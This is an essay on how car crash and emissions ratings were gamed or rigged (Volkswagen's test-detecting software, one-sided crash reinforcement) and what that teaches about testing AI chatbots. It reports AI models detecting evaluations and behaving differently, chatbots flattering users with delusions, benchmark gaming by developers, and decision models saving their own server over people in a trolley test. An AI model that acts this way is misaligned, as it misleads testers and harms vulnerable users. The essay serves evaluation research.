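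Crash databases do not record whether a crash was small-overlap, so the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. This probably hides much of the effect. IIHS had estimated that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate-overlap ratings. If the new designs helped only in that quarter, a 12% fall overall would mean a fall of nearly half in the crashes that the test imitates. But 12% could also be too high an estimate of the rating's effect. A car with a good rating is likely to be a newer design with other improvements, and the researchers did not adjust for those or for crash speed. Teoh and Monfort also work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings save lives.

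*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) compares Euro NCAP's stars with injuries in real crashes, using Swedish police reports of two-car collisions. Because both cars were in the same crash, differences in weather or location largely cancel out. For each star level, the paper divides the number of crashes in which the driver of the rated car was severely or fatally injured by the number in which the other driver was. The ratio was 0.61 for three-star cars (127 to 208) and 0.92 for two-star cars (135 to 146).

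Some of that gap came from weight, since the heavier car in a collision slows down less abruptly. After correcting for this, Lie and Tingvall got ratios of 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four, though they had only 59 crashes for four-star cars. They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no clear difference for minor injuries.

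Later Swedish police records of 202,360 two-car crashes show the same pattern. People in five-star cars had a 40% lower risk of death than people in two-star cars, and a 42% lower risk of permanent medical impairment. An earlier Swedish comparison had put the difference in deaths at 68%, plus or minus 32 points. It is well established that people in higher-rated cars fare better in crashes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

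In Germany, Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* applied the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank chatbots, to head-on collisions between cars. A car "won" if its driver was less badly injured than the other driver. The accident records included 235,047 rated cars but only 220 usable collisions, because both cars needed a rating, the ratings had to differ, and one driver had to be more badly injured than the other. Against a one-star car of equal weight, a four-star car won about 70% of the time. But a one-star car weighing 2,000 kg was an even match for a four-star car weighing 1,500 kg, so a buyer who looked only at the stars would miss the effect of weight, which was just as important.

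All these studies compare some cars with others, so they cannot show how many people would have died without published ratings. Lie and Tingvall warned that their result did not prove that the stars predict safety. A manufacturer that takes safety seriously will tend to do well in the tests anyway, while a car designed entirely for the tests might do badly on the road. Laws on crash protection also became stricter over the same period. The ratings deserve some of the credit for safer cars, and the small-overlap results are the best reason to think their share is substantial.

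### The conditions that made car ratings work

Car ratings depended on harm that testers could measure. Police count deaths, and sensors in a dummy's head and chest record forces that researchers can relate to injuries. IIHS had thousands of deaths a year in side crashes to learn from. AI testers can count wrong or flattering answers just as precisely, but it is much less clear how many points on a sycophancy test correspond to one more person harmed. For the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack, there are too few past cases to check a score against.

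The products also have to be comparable, and stay the same long enough for a rating to be useful. A car's structure stays the same until the manufacturer redesigns it, often for several years. An AI model's answers can change within days, as Himmelreich found with GPT-4o and the trolley problem, and can differ between the app and the API. But testing a model is cheap. IIHS wrecks a car in every crash test, while an AI tester can put the same thousand questions to every chatbot and repeat them every week. Some organisations already publish regular safety scores for AI models. AI therefore partly meets this condition, provided that each score carries a date and applies to the version that customers use. However, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise when testing a car's bodywork.

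Another condition is that somebody already knows how to fix the problem, as was often true for cars. Stability control was on sale before the moose test, and front seats already had the belts that back seats lacked. Ratings spread these remedies to the other cars and seats. Developers know roughly how to fix some faults in AI models, such as giving out-of-date voting information. But no developer yet knows how to guarantee that a model is honest, and a rating for honesty might mostly reward models that seem honest to the testers.

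Buyers must also care about the result. If an AI model flatters its user or gives bad medical advice, the customer suffers, as a driver does in a badly designed car. If it helps a fraudster or a hacker, the victims are other people, like the pedestrians in Euro NCAP's early tests. Ratings alone did little for pedestrians. In 2009 Euro NCAP made the protection of pedestrians and cyclists one of the four parts of its assessment, so manufacturers that wanted a high overall score had a reason to improve it. An AI rating could likewise include harm to third parties in its overall score.

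AI falls furthest short on real-world data. Researchers could check crash ratings because US and Swedish authorities keep crash records that identify the car models involved. Lie and Tingvall wanted such monitoring to continue in order to expose cars "built only for good results in crash tests". AI has no comparable public record of who came to harm, which model they were using and how many other people used it safely. Developers hold many of the conversations, but outsiders cannot examine them, and a user's later injury or loss may never appear in the chat. An independent body could start by asking developers for the rate of a defined fault in a random sample of real conversations, with an auditor to check the count. Without such data, it could not tell the public whether people using the top-scoring model were any safer.

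## How carmakers designed to the tests, and where testers went wrong

Crash records can show whether highly rated cars protect people better on average, but not how far a carmaker went beyond what the test required. Testers can check this more directly by changing one detail of a familiar test before carmakers have prepared for the change. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, did this in 2016, and its results are some of the clearest evidence on whether makers improve the product or only the score.

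### The side that nobody had crashed

In the small-overlap test, a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. IIHS at first ran it only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. By 2015 its engineers had noticed that some cars had extra metal in front only on the driver's side. Mays (2015), in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, asked every major carmaker whether it had strengthened only that side. Honda said its cars protected both sides equally, and Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, not for third-party tests. Toyota declined to answer, calling the information proprietary. GM, Nissan and Ford did not respond.

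IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. The table shows the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Intrusion is how far the crash pushes parts of the car into the space where people sit.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Same structure visible on both sides? | Passenger-side intrusion, compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
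| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door opened, which in a real crash could let the passenger be thrown out. The pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off completely.

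Four of the seven vehicles had a much weaker passenger side. Two of those four looked the same on both sides, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem. IIHS thought their makers had probably used a stronger material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side only. But a lower rating did not always mean that the maker had strengthened only one side. The Encore missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences between the two sides of the CR-V and the Tucson were small enough to be normal variation between crashes, and the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals may stiffen the driver's footwell anyway.

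The engineers also put the RAV4 and the CR-V through the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the moderate-overlap test on that side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had tested only the driver's side. The RAV4 did well on both sides in the moderate-overlap test but only on the driver's side in the small-overlap test, which matches where each test was run. This is strong evidence that the tests shaped the design, although carmakers had also had many more years to prepare for the older test.

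Toyota said it had taken "immediate steps" on the driver's side instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides, according to *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016). It said it had since improved both sides in vehicles built on its new platform, starting with the 2016 Prius. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute itself had encouraged carmakers to work on the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

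### Gaming or a sensible order of work

Toyota's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A carmaker facing a new test in 2012 could reinforce its existing models or wait years for their next redesign. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Drivers benefited sooner than if every carmaker had waited. At least one company, Hyundai, also strengthened both sides of a car without a passenger-side rating to aim for. Its previous Tucson had rated poor on the driver's side, and the redesigned one did well on both.

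But buyers who saw a good rating had no reason to think it covered only half the front of the car. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. Toyota could have told customers about the difference between the two sides when Mays asked, and IIHS could have explained the limits of its rating more clearly while it was encouraging one-sided design changes. Makers also had little commercial reason to strengthen the passenger side if nobody was going to test it.

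IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its highest award. Of the first 13 midsize cars, 10 rated good, one acceptable and two marginal (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). No car's structure was rated poor or marginal. Mueller thought some manufacturers had taken notice since the 2016 study, because many of the cars had better passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test. The sixteen months between the study and the ratings were a short time to redesign a car's structure, so the airbags are better evidence of a response than the stronger bodies. The earlier study tested SUVs, so it is hard to say how much had changed.

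Older designs took longer to improve. Subaru's Forester kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. In June 2018 the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee failed the passenger-side test, and the Jeep's passenger door came open. The Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, had told Mays that it did not design for third-party tests. An IIHS spokesman suggested to Michigan Public (2018) that both models had gone on sale before the test existed. The next year, Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger-side protection* reported that six of the 11 pickups IIHS had tested were rated marginal or poor, with only Toyota's Tundra rated poor. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

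The sequence supports Toyota's claim that the driver-side repairs were a first step, but many makers improved the passenger side only after IIHS began testing it. The 12% lower risk of death among drivers of well-rated vehicles does not show whether their passengers were safer in the meantime.

Ford made a similar choice with the F-150, the best-selling vehicle in the United States. For 2015 it reinforced the front frame of the crew cab, which has four full doors, but not the frame of the smaller extended cab. IIHS (2015) had planned to test only the crew cab, because it normally tests the best-selling version of a vehicle. After people asked about the extended cab, it tested both. The crew cab earned a good rating and the extended cab a marginal one. The crash pushed the extended cab's steering column back nearly eight inches towards the driver. Extended cabs were common, making up 43% of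 2013-model pickups, against 50% for crew cabs.

Claims Journal's *New Aluminum Ford F-150 Crash Test Reveals Serious Injury Risk* (2015) reports Ford's explanation that it had strengthened the best-selling version first and that IIHS had introduced the test halfway through the truck's development. Since IIHS also chose the best-selling version to test, Ford would have made the same choice whether it wanted to protect the most customers or get the best rating. Ford strengthened the extended cab the following year and said it would do the same for the regular cab, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*.

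### Volkswagen's test mode

Toyota and Ford made some of their customers safer, but Volkswagen made its diesel cars cleaner only when regulators were measuring them. In 2006, its engineers began working on a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they decided to cheat after concluding that they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough people would want to buy.

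American regulators tested emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The car followed a published sequence of speeds, and Volkswagen's software checked whether the driving matched it. The software's inputs included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If these matched a test, the car used its full emissions controls. Otherwise it reduced them, and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

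When parts began to fail in some of Volkswagen's cars around 2012, engineers suspected that the test mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test. They also used the angle of the steering wheel to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road, telling owners and regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

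Outsiders exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team from West Virginia University to fit portable equipment to three diesel cars. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes routes chosen to represent city driving in California, and a trip of nearly 4,000 km in one of the cars. The team also had two of the cars tested on a state laboratory's dynamometer. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

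These results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) notes that diesel vehicles in general emit more on the road than in the laboratory, for reasons that include engine settings, faulty equipment and poor maintenance. Volkswagen staff took advantage of this by offering regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months after the university published its results in March 2014. California's regulator tested the cars itself and asked increasingly specific questions, and in September 2015 the EPA formally accused the company.

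Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. It also had to test its vehicles on the road with the type of portable equipment that had exposed it. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added checks for hidden software to its own testing, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness* found that cars repaired under the recall emitted 83% less nitrogen oxide on the road than unrepaired ones, and fully repaired cars 91% less.

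### Designing, choosing and detecting

"Gaming a test" covers at least three practices that affect customers very differently. A maker that designs to the test does improve the product, but mainly in the conditions the tester uses. The RAV4's driver, for example, got a stronger car. A tester can find the limits of the improvement by running a close variant of the test, as IIHS did.

A carmaker can also make its results look better without changing its cars, by choosing what to submit. IIHS lets carmakers run some of the crash tests themselves and send in the results, which saves it time and lets it rate more models. A company could crash several cars and report only the best result. If the intrusion measured in identical crashes had a standard deviation of one inch, the best of three crashes would show about 0.85 inches less intrusion than average. Carmakers also decide which models to submit,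 so the first ratings from such a scheme will probably look better than the market as a whole.

IIHS limits these risks by running occasional audit tests. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) required companies to submit video, photographs, intrusion measurements and the full sensor records from the dummies. A manufacturer with no history of IIHS ratings could submit only the passenger-side small-overlap test, and only for a vehicle that had already earned a good driver-side rating in IIHS's own crash test. However, IIHS destroyed the detailed data once it had settled the rating, so outsiders could not recheck it. AI developers can test many versions more easily than carmakers, who must crash a car for each test. Meta tried many versions on Chatbot Arena, then announced a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released.

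If a product can detect a test, customers may learn nothing from its score about how it performs in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars would have kept passing the official test even if the regulator had repeated it or bought the cars anonymously from dealers, because every car had software that detected the test. Investigators had to measure the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. AI testers face a similar problem when models detect that they are being evaluated, even if no developer intended them to.

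### NBC's truck fire

Testers can mislead the public too. In November 1992 the American television programme *Dateline NBC* reported on General Motors pickups from the 1973 to 1987 model years, whose fuel tanks sat outside the main frame, exposed to side collisions. The report included real accidents and interviews, but it also showed a staged collision in which a truck caught fire. NBC did not tell viewers that its contractors had attached model-rocket engines to the truck and set them off by remote control to make sure any leaking fuel would ignite.

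GM's investigators found the trucks in a junkyard and recovered the fuel tank. NBC had said the crash punctured it, but X-rays showed no hole. GM argued that fuel had escaped because the filler cap did not fit, and that the other car had been going faster than NBC said. NBC at first stood by the report, and its experts maintained that a broken headlight, not the rockets, had lit the fuel. GM sued in February 1993. The next day NBC apologised on air and agreed to pay about $2 million towards GM's investigation, and GM dropped the suit. The president of NBC News resigned within weeks.

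The trucks may still have been unsafe even though NBC rigged its test. In October 1994 the US transportation secretary announced an initial finding that they had a safety defect, and linked the placement of their fuel tanks to about 150 deaths. GM disputed this and pointed out that the trucks had met the federal standard for fuel leaks. That December the government settled without a recall, and GM agreed to pay about $51 million for safety programmes. NBC already had real accidents to report, and by adding a faked demonstration it let GM turn attention from the trucks to the broadcast.

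### Suzuki and the Samurai

NBC admitted fault within a day of the lawsuit, but Suzuki and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, argued for years about whether a test of Suzuki's small off-road vehicle, the Samurai, had been unfair. In 1988 the magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" because it had tipped onto two wheels when drivers swerved as if to avoid an obstacle. Only supports that the testers had fitted to its sides kept it from rolling over. Sales collapsed after the rating.

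Suzuki sued in 1996, accusing the magazine of rigging the test to get a result it had already decided on. Staff drivers had taken the Samurai through the original course more than 30 times without tipping it. Witnesses said an editor then remarked that if nobody else could roll the car, he would. Another senior staff member drove it and eventually got it to tip. The testers then made the swerve in the course sharper, and the Samurai tipped again.

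Consumers Union replied that the Samurai had first tipped on the original course. It said the new course was meant to reproduce the path on which the car had tipped, and that the other vehicles tested there had stayed upright. It also cited a 1985 internal Suzuki memo that warned of the car's tendency to roll over and urged the company to prepare for the publicity.

In 1988 the government's road-safety agency, NHTSA, refused a petition to recall the Samurai. It found that the car's rollover record was within the range of similar vehicles and that the magazine's test procedure had no scientific basis. A trial judge dismissed Suzuki's suit in 2000, but an appeals court revived it in 2002 by two votes to one. The majority held that a jury could reasonably conclude that the magazine had rigged the test, but did not decide whether it had. The two sides settled in July 2004, before trial. Consumers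 Union paid nothing and did not retract the rating, but stated that it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving.

Even an honest tester can get a misleading result by repeating a test until the car tips. A car with a 2% chance of tipping on each run has a 55% chance of tipping at least once in 40 runs, so a fair comparison gives every vehicle the same number of runs. A driver who expects a car to tip may also steer more sharply without meaning to. When NHTSA later introduced its own driving test for rollovers, it used a machine to turn the steering wheel. People who share chatbot failures often retry a prompt until one model gets it wrong, but give its rivals a single attempt.

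### How testers protect their results

IIHS normally pays for the cars it buys from dealers, but a manufacturer that asks for a test outside the regular schedule has to reimburse it, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. Buying cars anonymously does not protect against a fault or trick that the maker builds into every unit, as Volkswagen's fraud shows.

To catch cars designed to the test, testers have to check things carmakers don't expect them to check. For its roof-strength test, IIHS chose at random which side of the roof to crush. A company that strengthened only one side would have had a 50% chance of going undetected with one model, but only a 3% chance with five. IIHS now runs its small-overlap crash test on both sides of the car. After the F-150 results, it planned to rate several versions of the other pickups it was testing that year.

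Other changes came from comparing the tests with what happens on the road. IIHS (2025) reports that it began testing automatic braking for pedestrians in daylight in 2019 and added a night test in 2022, after finding that most systems worked poorly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes occur. Carmakers had also often sold their best headlights only as expensive options. IIHS explains that a model can win either of its 2026 awards only if every version has headlights rated acceptable or good, so a carmaker can't earn one with a well-equipped version that few people buy.

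When IIHS made its side test harder in 2021, only one of 20 small SUVs rated good, according to *IIHS Toughens Up Crash Tests, Many SUVs Fail*. Dropping a test instead of making it harder can be a mistake. In 2022, IIHS ended its test for whiplash, a neck injury common in rear-end crashes, because nearly every seat did well. But people were still getting hurt, and insurance claims showed that some seats protected them better than others in ways the test could not measure. *4 SUVs Get Top Rating in New IIHS Whiplash Protection Test* describes the test that replaced it.

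IIHS also publishes its methods. Its *Test protocols and technical information* lists versions of the original moderate-overlap procedure dating from 1996 to 2021, along with drawings of the barriers and the calculators that turn measurements into ratings. A carmaker that thinks a result is unfair can repeat the crash. If NBC and *Consumer Reports* had published their methods like this, viewers would have known about the rockets, and readers could have judged the new course for themselves.

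The drawback of publishing a test is that carmakers can write software to exploit it, as Volkswagen did. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing their method but withholding some details. IIHS, for example, told carmakers exactly how it would crush a roof but not which side it would crush.

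## Do fixes to AI models reach beyond the prompt that went viral?

IIHS exposed weak passenger sides by running a crash test that some carmakers had not prepared for. People can run a similar test on an AI model at almost no cost. If a chatbot used to recommend walking to the car wash and now recommends driving, a tester can ask about a tyre shop or a vehicle inspection across the road and see whether it still recommends driving.

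### How a variant test works

A variant test compares a chatbot's answers to the viral prompt with its answers to similar prompts, ideally both before and after the developer's fix. The invented figures below show how often a chatbot might answer well.

| | Famous prompt | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 20% | 25% |
| After a narrow fix | 95% | 27% |
| After a general fix | 95% | 88% |

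A tester can tell which fix the developer made only by running the variants enough times. If the true success rates were 95% for the famous prompt and 80% for the variants, the tester would need about 75 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Scores from before the fix matter because the variants may be harder than the original prompt. If nobody recorded those scores, a tester can compare several developers' models instead. A variant that every model struggles with is probably harder, but if only one model does much better on the famous prompt than on the variants, its developer may have trained on that prompt.

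Testers also have to decide how much to change the original prompt. Rewording it shows whether the model depends on particular phrases, and changing the subject shows whether it has learned the underlying skill. But even a good general fix will fail if the variant is different enough, so testers need some idea of what the fix should have covered.

A well-documented narrow fix comes from advertising. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. When Japanese regulators were investigating scam advertisements, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found in Japan, instead of screening out scam advertisements systematically. A regulator repeating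 the usual searches would have seen an improvement that other searches might not have shown.

Godinot and colleagues also calculate how few answers a company has to change to pass an audit when it knows the questions. Suppose an auditor puts 400 cases to a yes-or-no system, 200 from each of two groups, to see whether it favours one group. The company can hide a difference of one percentage point by flipping two answers. If the auditor secretly knows the system's true answers to 20 of the 400 cases, there is only about a 10% chance that those 20 include a flipped one. The researchers propose making the company answer a much larger set without knowing which cases count, so that it has to falsify many more answers to pass. Public testing already has some of this protection, because a developer can't be sure which variants testers will try.

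### The pelican on a bicycle

One of the most thorough variant tests of a famous prompt concerns drawing rather than safety. Willison asks for his pelican as an SVG, a picture written as code that lists shapes and their positions, so a model that produces only text can still draw one. His results are often among the most popular comments in Hacker News discussions of new models, which gives developers some reason to care how well their models draw pelicans.

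Readers often ask Willison whether developers train models for his test, which asks for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) replied that they would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent one, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal that the developer had trained for the test. He added that even the best models still drew laughably bad pelicans, so any secret training was not working well. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also denied that the company optimises its models for SVG art.

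The argument works only if somebody makes the comparison carefully. Willison described his own checks as random spot checks when he praised a much more systematic study in July 2026. In that study, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts in almost the original wording. Seven models, each from a different developer, drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 images for about $80. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each picture from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

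The famous pair, a pelican on a bicycle, ranked 42nd of 48. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. These rankings don't rule out that developers trained on the famous pair, because it may be unusually hard to draw, and a model trained on it could still draw it worse than a cat on a skateboard. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, a frame that reaches both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judging model found a part missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures.

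Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that separates several influences on a score. In simplified form, his was:

score = developer's general level + difficulty of the pair + developer's extra for pelicans + developer's extra for bicycles + developer's extra for the famous pair + chance

Suppose developers on average score 0.4 points below their general level on the famous pair, a pelican on a bicycle. A developer whose general level is 4.0 should then get about 3.6, so a score of 4.2 is 0.6 better than expected. If its pelicans are 0.1 better than expected on every vehicle, and its bicycles 0.1 better with every animal, the remaining 0.4 is specific to the famous pair, which would suggest the developer had trained on it.

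Castillo found no such pattern. The developers' extras for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was close to statistical significance. For the famous pair, the largest extra was GLM-5.2's, at +0.35, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. The only result significant at the usual 5% level was Gemini 3.5 Flash's extra of +0.27 for bicycles (p = 0.022).

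Castillo had run 21 tests at a 5% threshold, three for each of seven developers, so he expected about one false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one was 66%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.24%, and Gemini's result is far from meeting that. Even if the effect is real, it applies to bicycles with any of the eight riders, so it is weak evidence that Gemini was trained on the pelican.

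These results rule out only a large effect. The confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, partly because each model drew the famous pair only three times. At that width, even a true boost of 0.6 points would reach significance only about half the time. Halving the width would take about four times as many images.

The regression also compares each developer with the average developer. If all seven had trained on the pelican to the same extent, the shared improvement would be attributed to the famous pair being easy. The pair's low rank is some evidence against such shared training, but the pair could have ranked even lower without it.

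The study also cannot detect a developer that trained on SVG drawings in general, or on many animals riding many vehicles, because such a developer would improve on all 48 prompts and look like one with a better model. According to Castillo, Google openly optimises for SVGs. Training this broadly is in one sense the general fix that Willison's threat encourages, since a developer that expects him to try an otter on a scooter has to teach its model to draw more than pelicans. Testing whether the skill carries over to diagrams or maps would require a different set of prompts.

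The direction the pictures faced is weak evidence that models had memorised one composition, as some people suspected. All 21 pictures of the famous pair faced right, and no other pair faced the same way every time. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures faced right, as did 20 of the 21 pictures of an antelope on a scooter. If a pair had a 95% chance of facing right in each picture, all 21 would face right about a third of the time. Castillo also looked for recurring scenery and found more of it in pictures of other pairs, such as the sun in every picture of a flamingo on a boat.

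The study is reasonable evidence that none of these developers made a large improvement specific to pelican drawings. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a bad pelican makes people laugh. Developers therefore have much more reason to fix safety faults quickly, by whatever method works.

### Chatbots and users with delusions

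Much of the evidence on safety behaviour comes from simulated conversations. In Paech's Spiral-Bench, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, excitable "seeker" who talks to the chatbot under test. The seeker pursues a conspiracy theory in some of the 30 conversations, and develops wild ideas or shows signs of mania in others. Each conversation lasts 20 turns, and nobody tells the chatbot that the user is artificial.

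GPT-5 grades every reply. The chatbot earns credit for disagreeing, calming the user, moving to a safer subject or suggesting professional help. It loses credit for flattery, escalation, harmful advice, treating delusions as true or making wild claims about consciousness. A weighted average of these grades gives a score from 0 to 100. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that GPT-5 scored highest in the first results, at 87, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lowest, at 22.4. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o, which surprised even McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee.

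At about the same time, Claude Sonnet 4 did well in another test, in which Grok-4 played nine people who were becoming psychotic. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two tests used different kinds of characters. The people Grok-4 played had usually been through a recent blow, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, and were losing touch with family and friends. The characters in Spiral-Bench were mostly curious and enthusiastic. There was no apparent change when Kimi K2 played the distressed characters instead, and pasting messages from Spiral-Bench into Claude's own app produced the bad replies again. These were quick checks, but they suggest that the model responded well to users who were visibly suffering and badly to those who were only excited.

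A narrow fix could create the same blind spot. After a news story about a user in crisis, a developer might train its model on conversations with distressed people and see excellent results, while cheerful users kept hearing that they had discovered new laws of physics.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app

Kirgis and colleagues adapted Spiral-Bench to test chatbots in the app, where most people use them. They ran 14 of its opening prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, producing 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 wrote the user's messages, and research assistants pasted them into the app by hand. Two research assistants graded the replies for four good behaviours and four bad ones, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3. Their grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, though the main results held when GPT-5 did the grading.

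In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The conversations covered vaccines, UFOs, control of the weather, mania and home-made science, so OpenAI did more than correct one notorious answer. The change followed a period of intense criticism and lawsuits, which fits the view that public pressure works, but the study can't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of research OpenAI would have done anyway.

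GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently typing to the chatbot the whole time. GPT-5 responded approvingly and didn't question the story.

Both models suggested outside help about equally often in the app. GPT-4o suggested it most often around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 suggested it increasingly often towards the end. A delusional user may need help most after an hour of escalation, so GPT-5's pattern is probably safer. Someone who tested only the first few replies would have concluded that GPT-4o's was.

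GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 conversations from early October 2025 with Paech's from mid-August, using the same 14 prompts and the same endpoint (the API address for a particular model). In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin, while GPT-4o's behaviour had hardly changed. The August figures seem inconsistent with GPT-5's top score on Spiral-Bench, but OpenAI offered more than one version of GPT-5 through the API, and the comparison left out 16 of the 30 prompts.

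Spiral-Bench's code and conversations were public during those weeks. OpenAI may have made the model safer in general, trained it on conversations like these, or replaced it for unrelated reasons. Testing both versions with new characters and new delusions would have helped show which. Outsiders could not run that test in October because the endpoint no longer served the August version.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used real chat transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers gave each model 589 conversation histories from these transcripts, each ending with a user message, and asked for the next reply. Every model's replies were less delusional and less sycophantic than the chatbots' replies in the transcripts, and gave less help with harmful plans. But newer and larger models weren't always better, and GPT-5.4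 produced more delusional replies when given more of the earlier conversation.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it also did much better than it had in the transcripts when Moore and colleagues reran it. They expected this because they had selected conversations that went badly. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and researchers collect only the harmful ones, rerunning the same model will produce about 90% fewer harmful replies. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories of earlier chats that the rerun lacked.

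The same problem affects anyone who retries a viral prompt, because people shared it for its bad reply. A fair retest compares the new model with a rerun of the old one rather than with the screenshot.

### Improvements that nobody had retested

Developers often answer a bad result by saying that they have already improved the model. The campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested chatbots in late 2025, and companies responded that their models had become safer since then. CCDH's results did not cover the newer models, so readers had no independent evidence of whether the companies were right. Developers can nearly always give this reply, because they may well have released a new version by the time a campaign group has analysed its results and asked for comment.

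NPR described a similar disagreement in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics. Of the answers from October, 14% were wrong or out of date, and for Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. This is plausible, since the API lacks the apps' system prompts, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, which suggests that missing safeguards explain little of the error rate.

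Microsoft, whose Copilot got about one answer in four wrong, said it had improved the chatbot's election answers. A tester could easily check this with a variant test, repeating the original questions and then asking the same things about other states and deadlines. If Copilot got the original questions right and the new ones wrong, Microsoft had probably corrected individual answers. If Copilot did equally well on both, Microsoft may have connected it to a reliable source of voting information, which would also help people whose questions nobody had tested.

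### Hanzo's answer to the trolley test

Hanzo AI, which sells decision models, responded in October 2026 to the trolley test in which such models sometimes saved their own server instead of people. Its founder, Kelling, ran 5,240 setups, as many as Landes had used, on several well-known models and on Hanzo's own model, Kai 1.9. He presented Kai as the safer choice.

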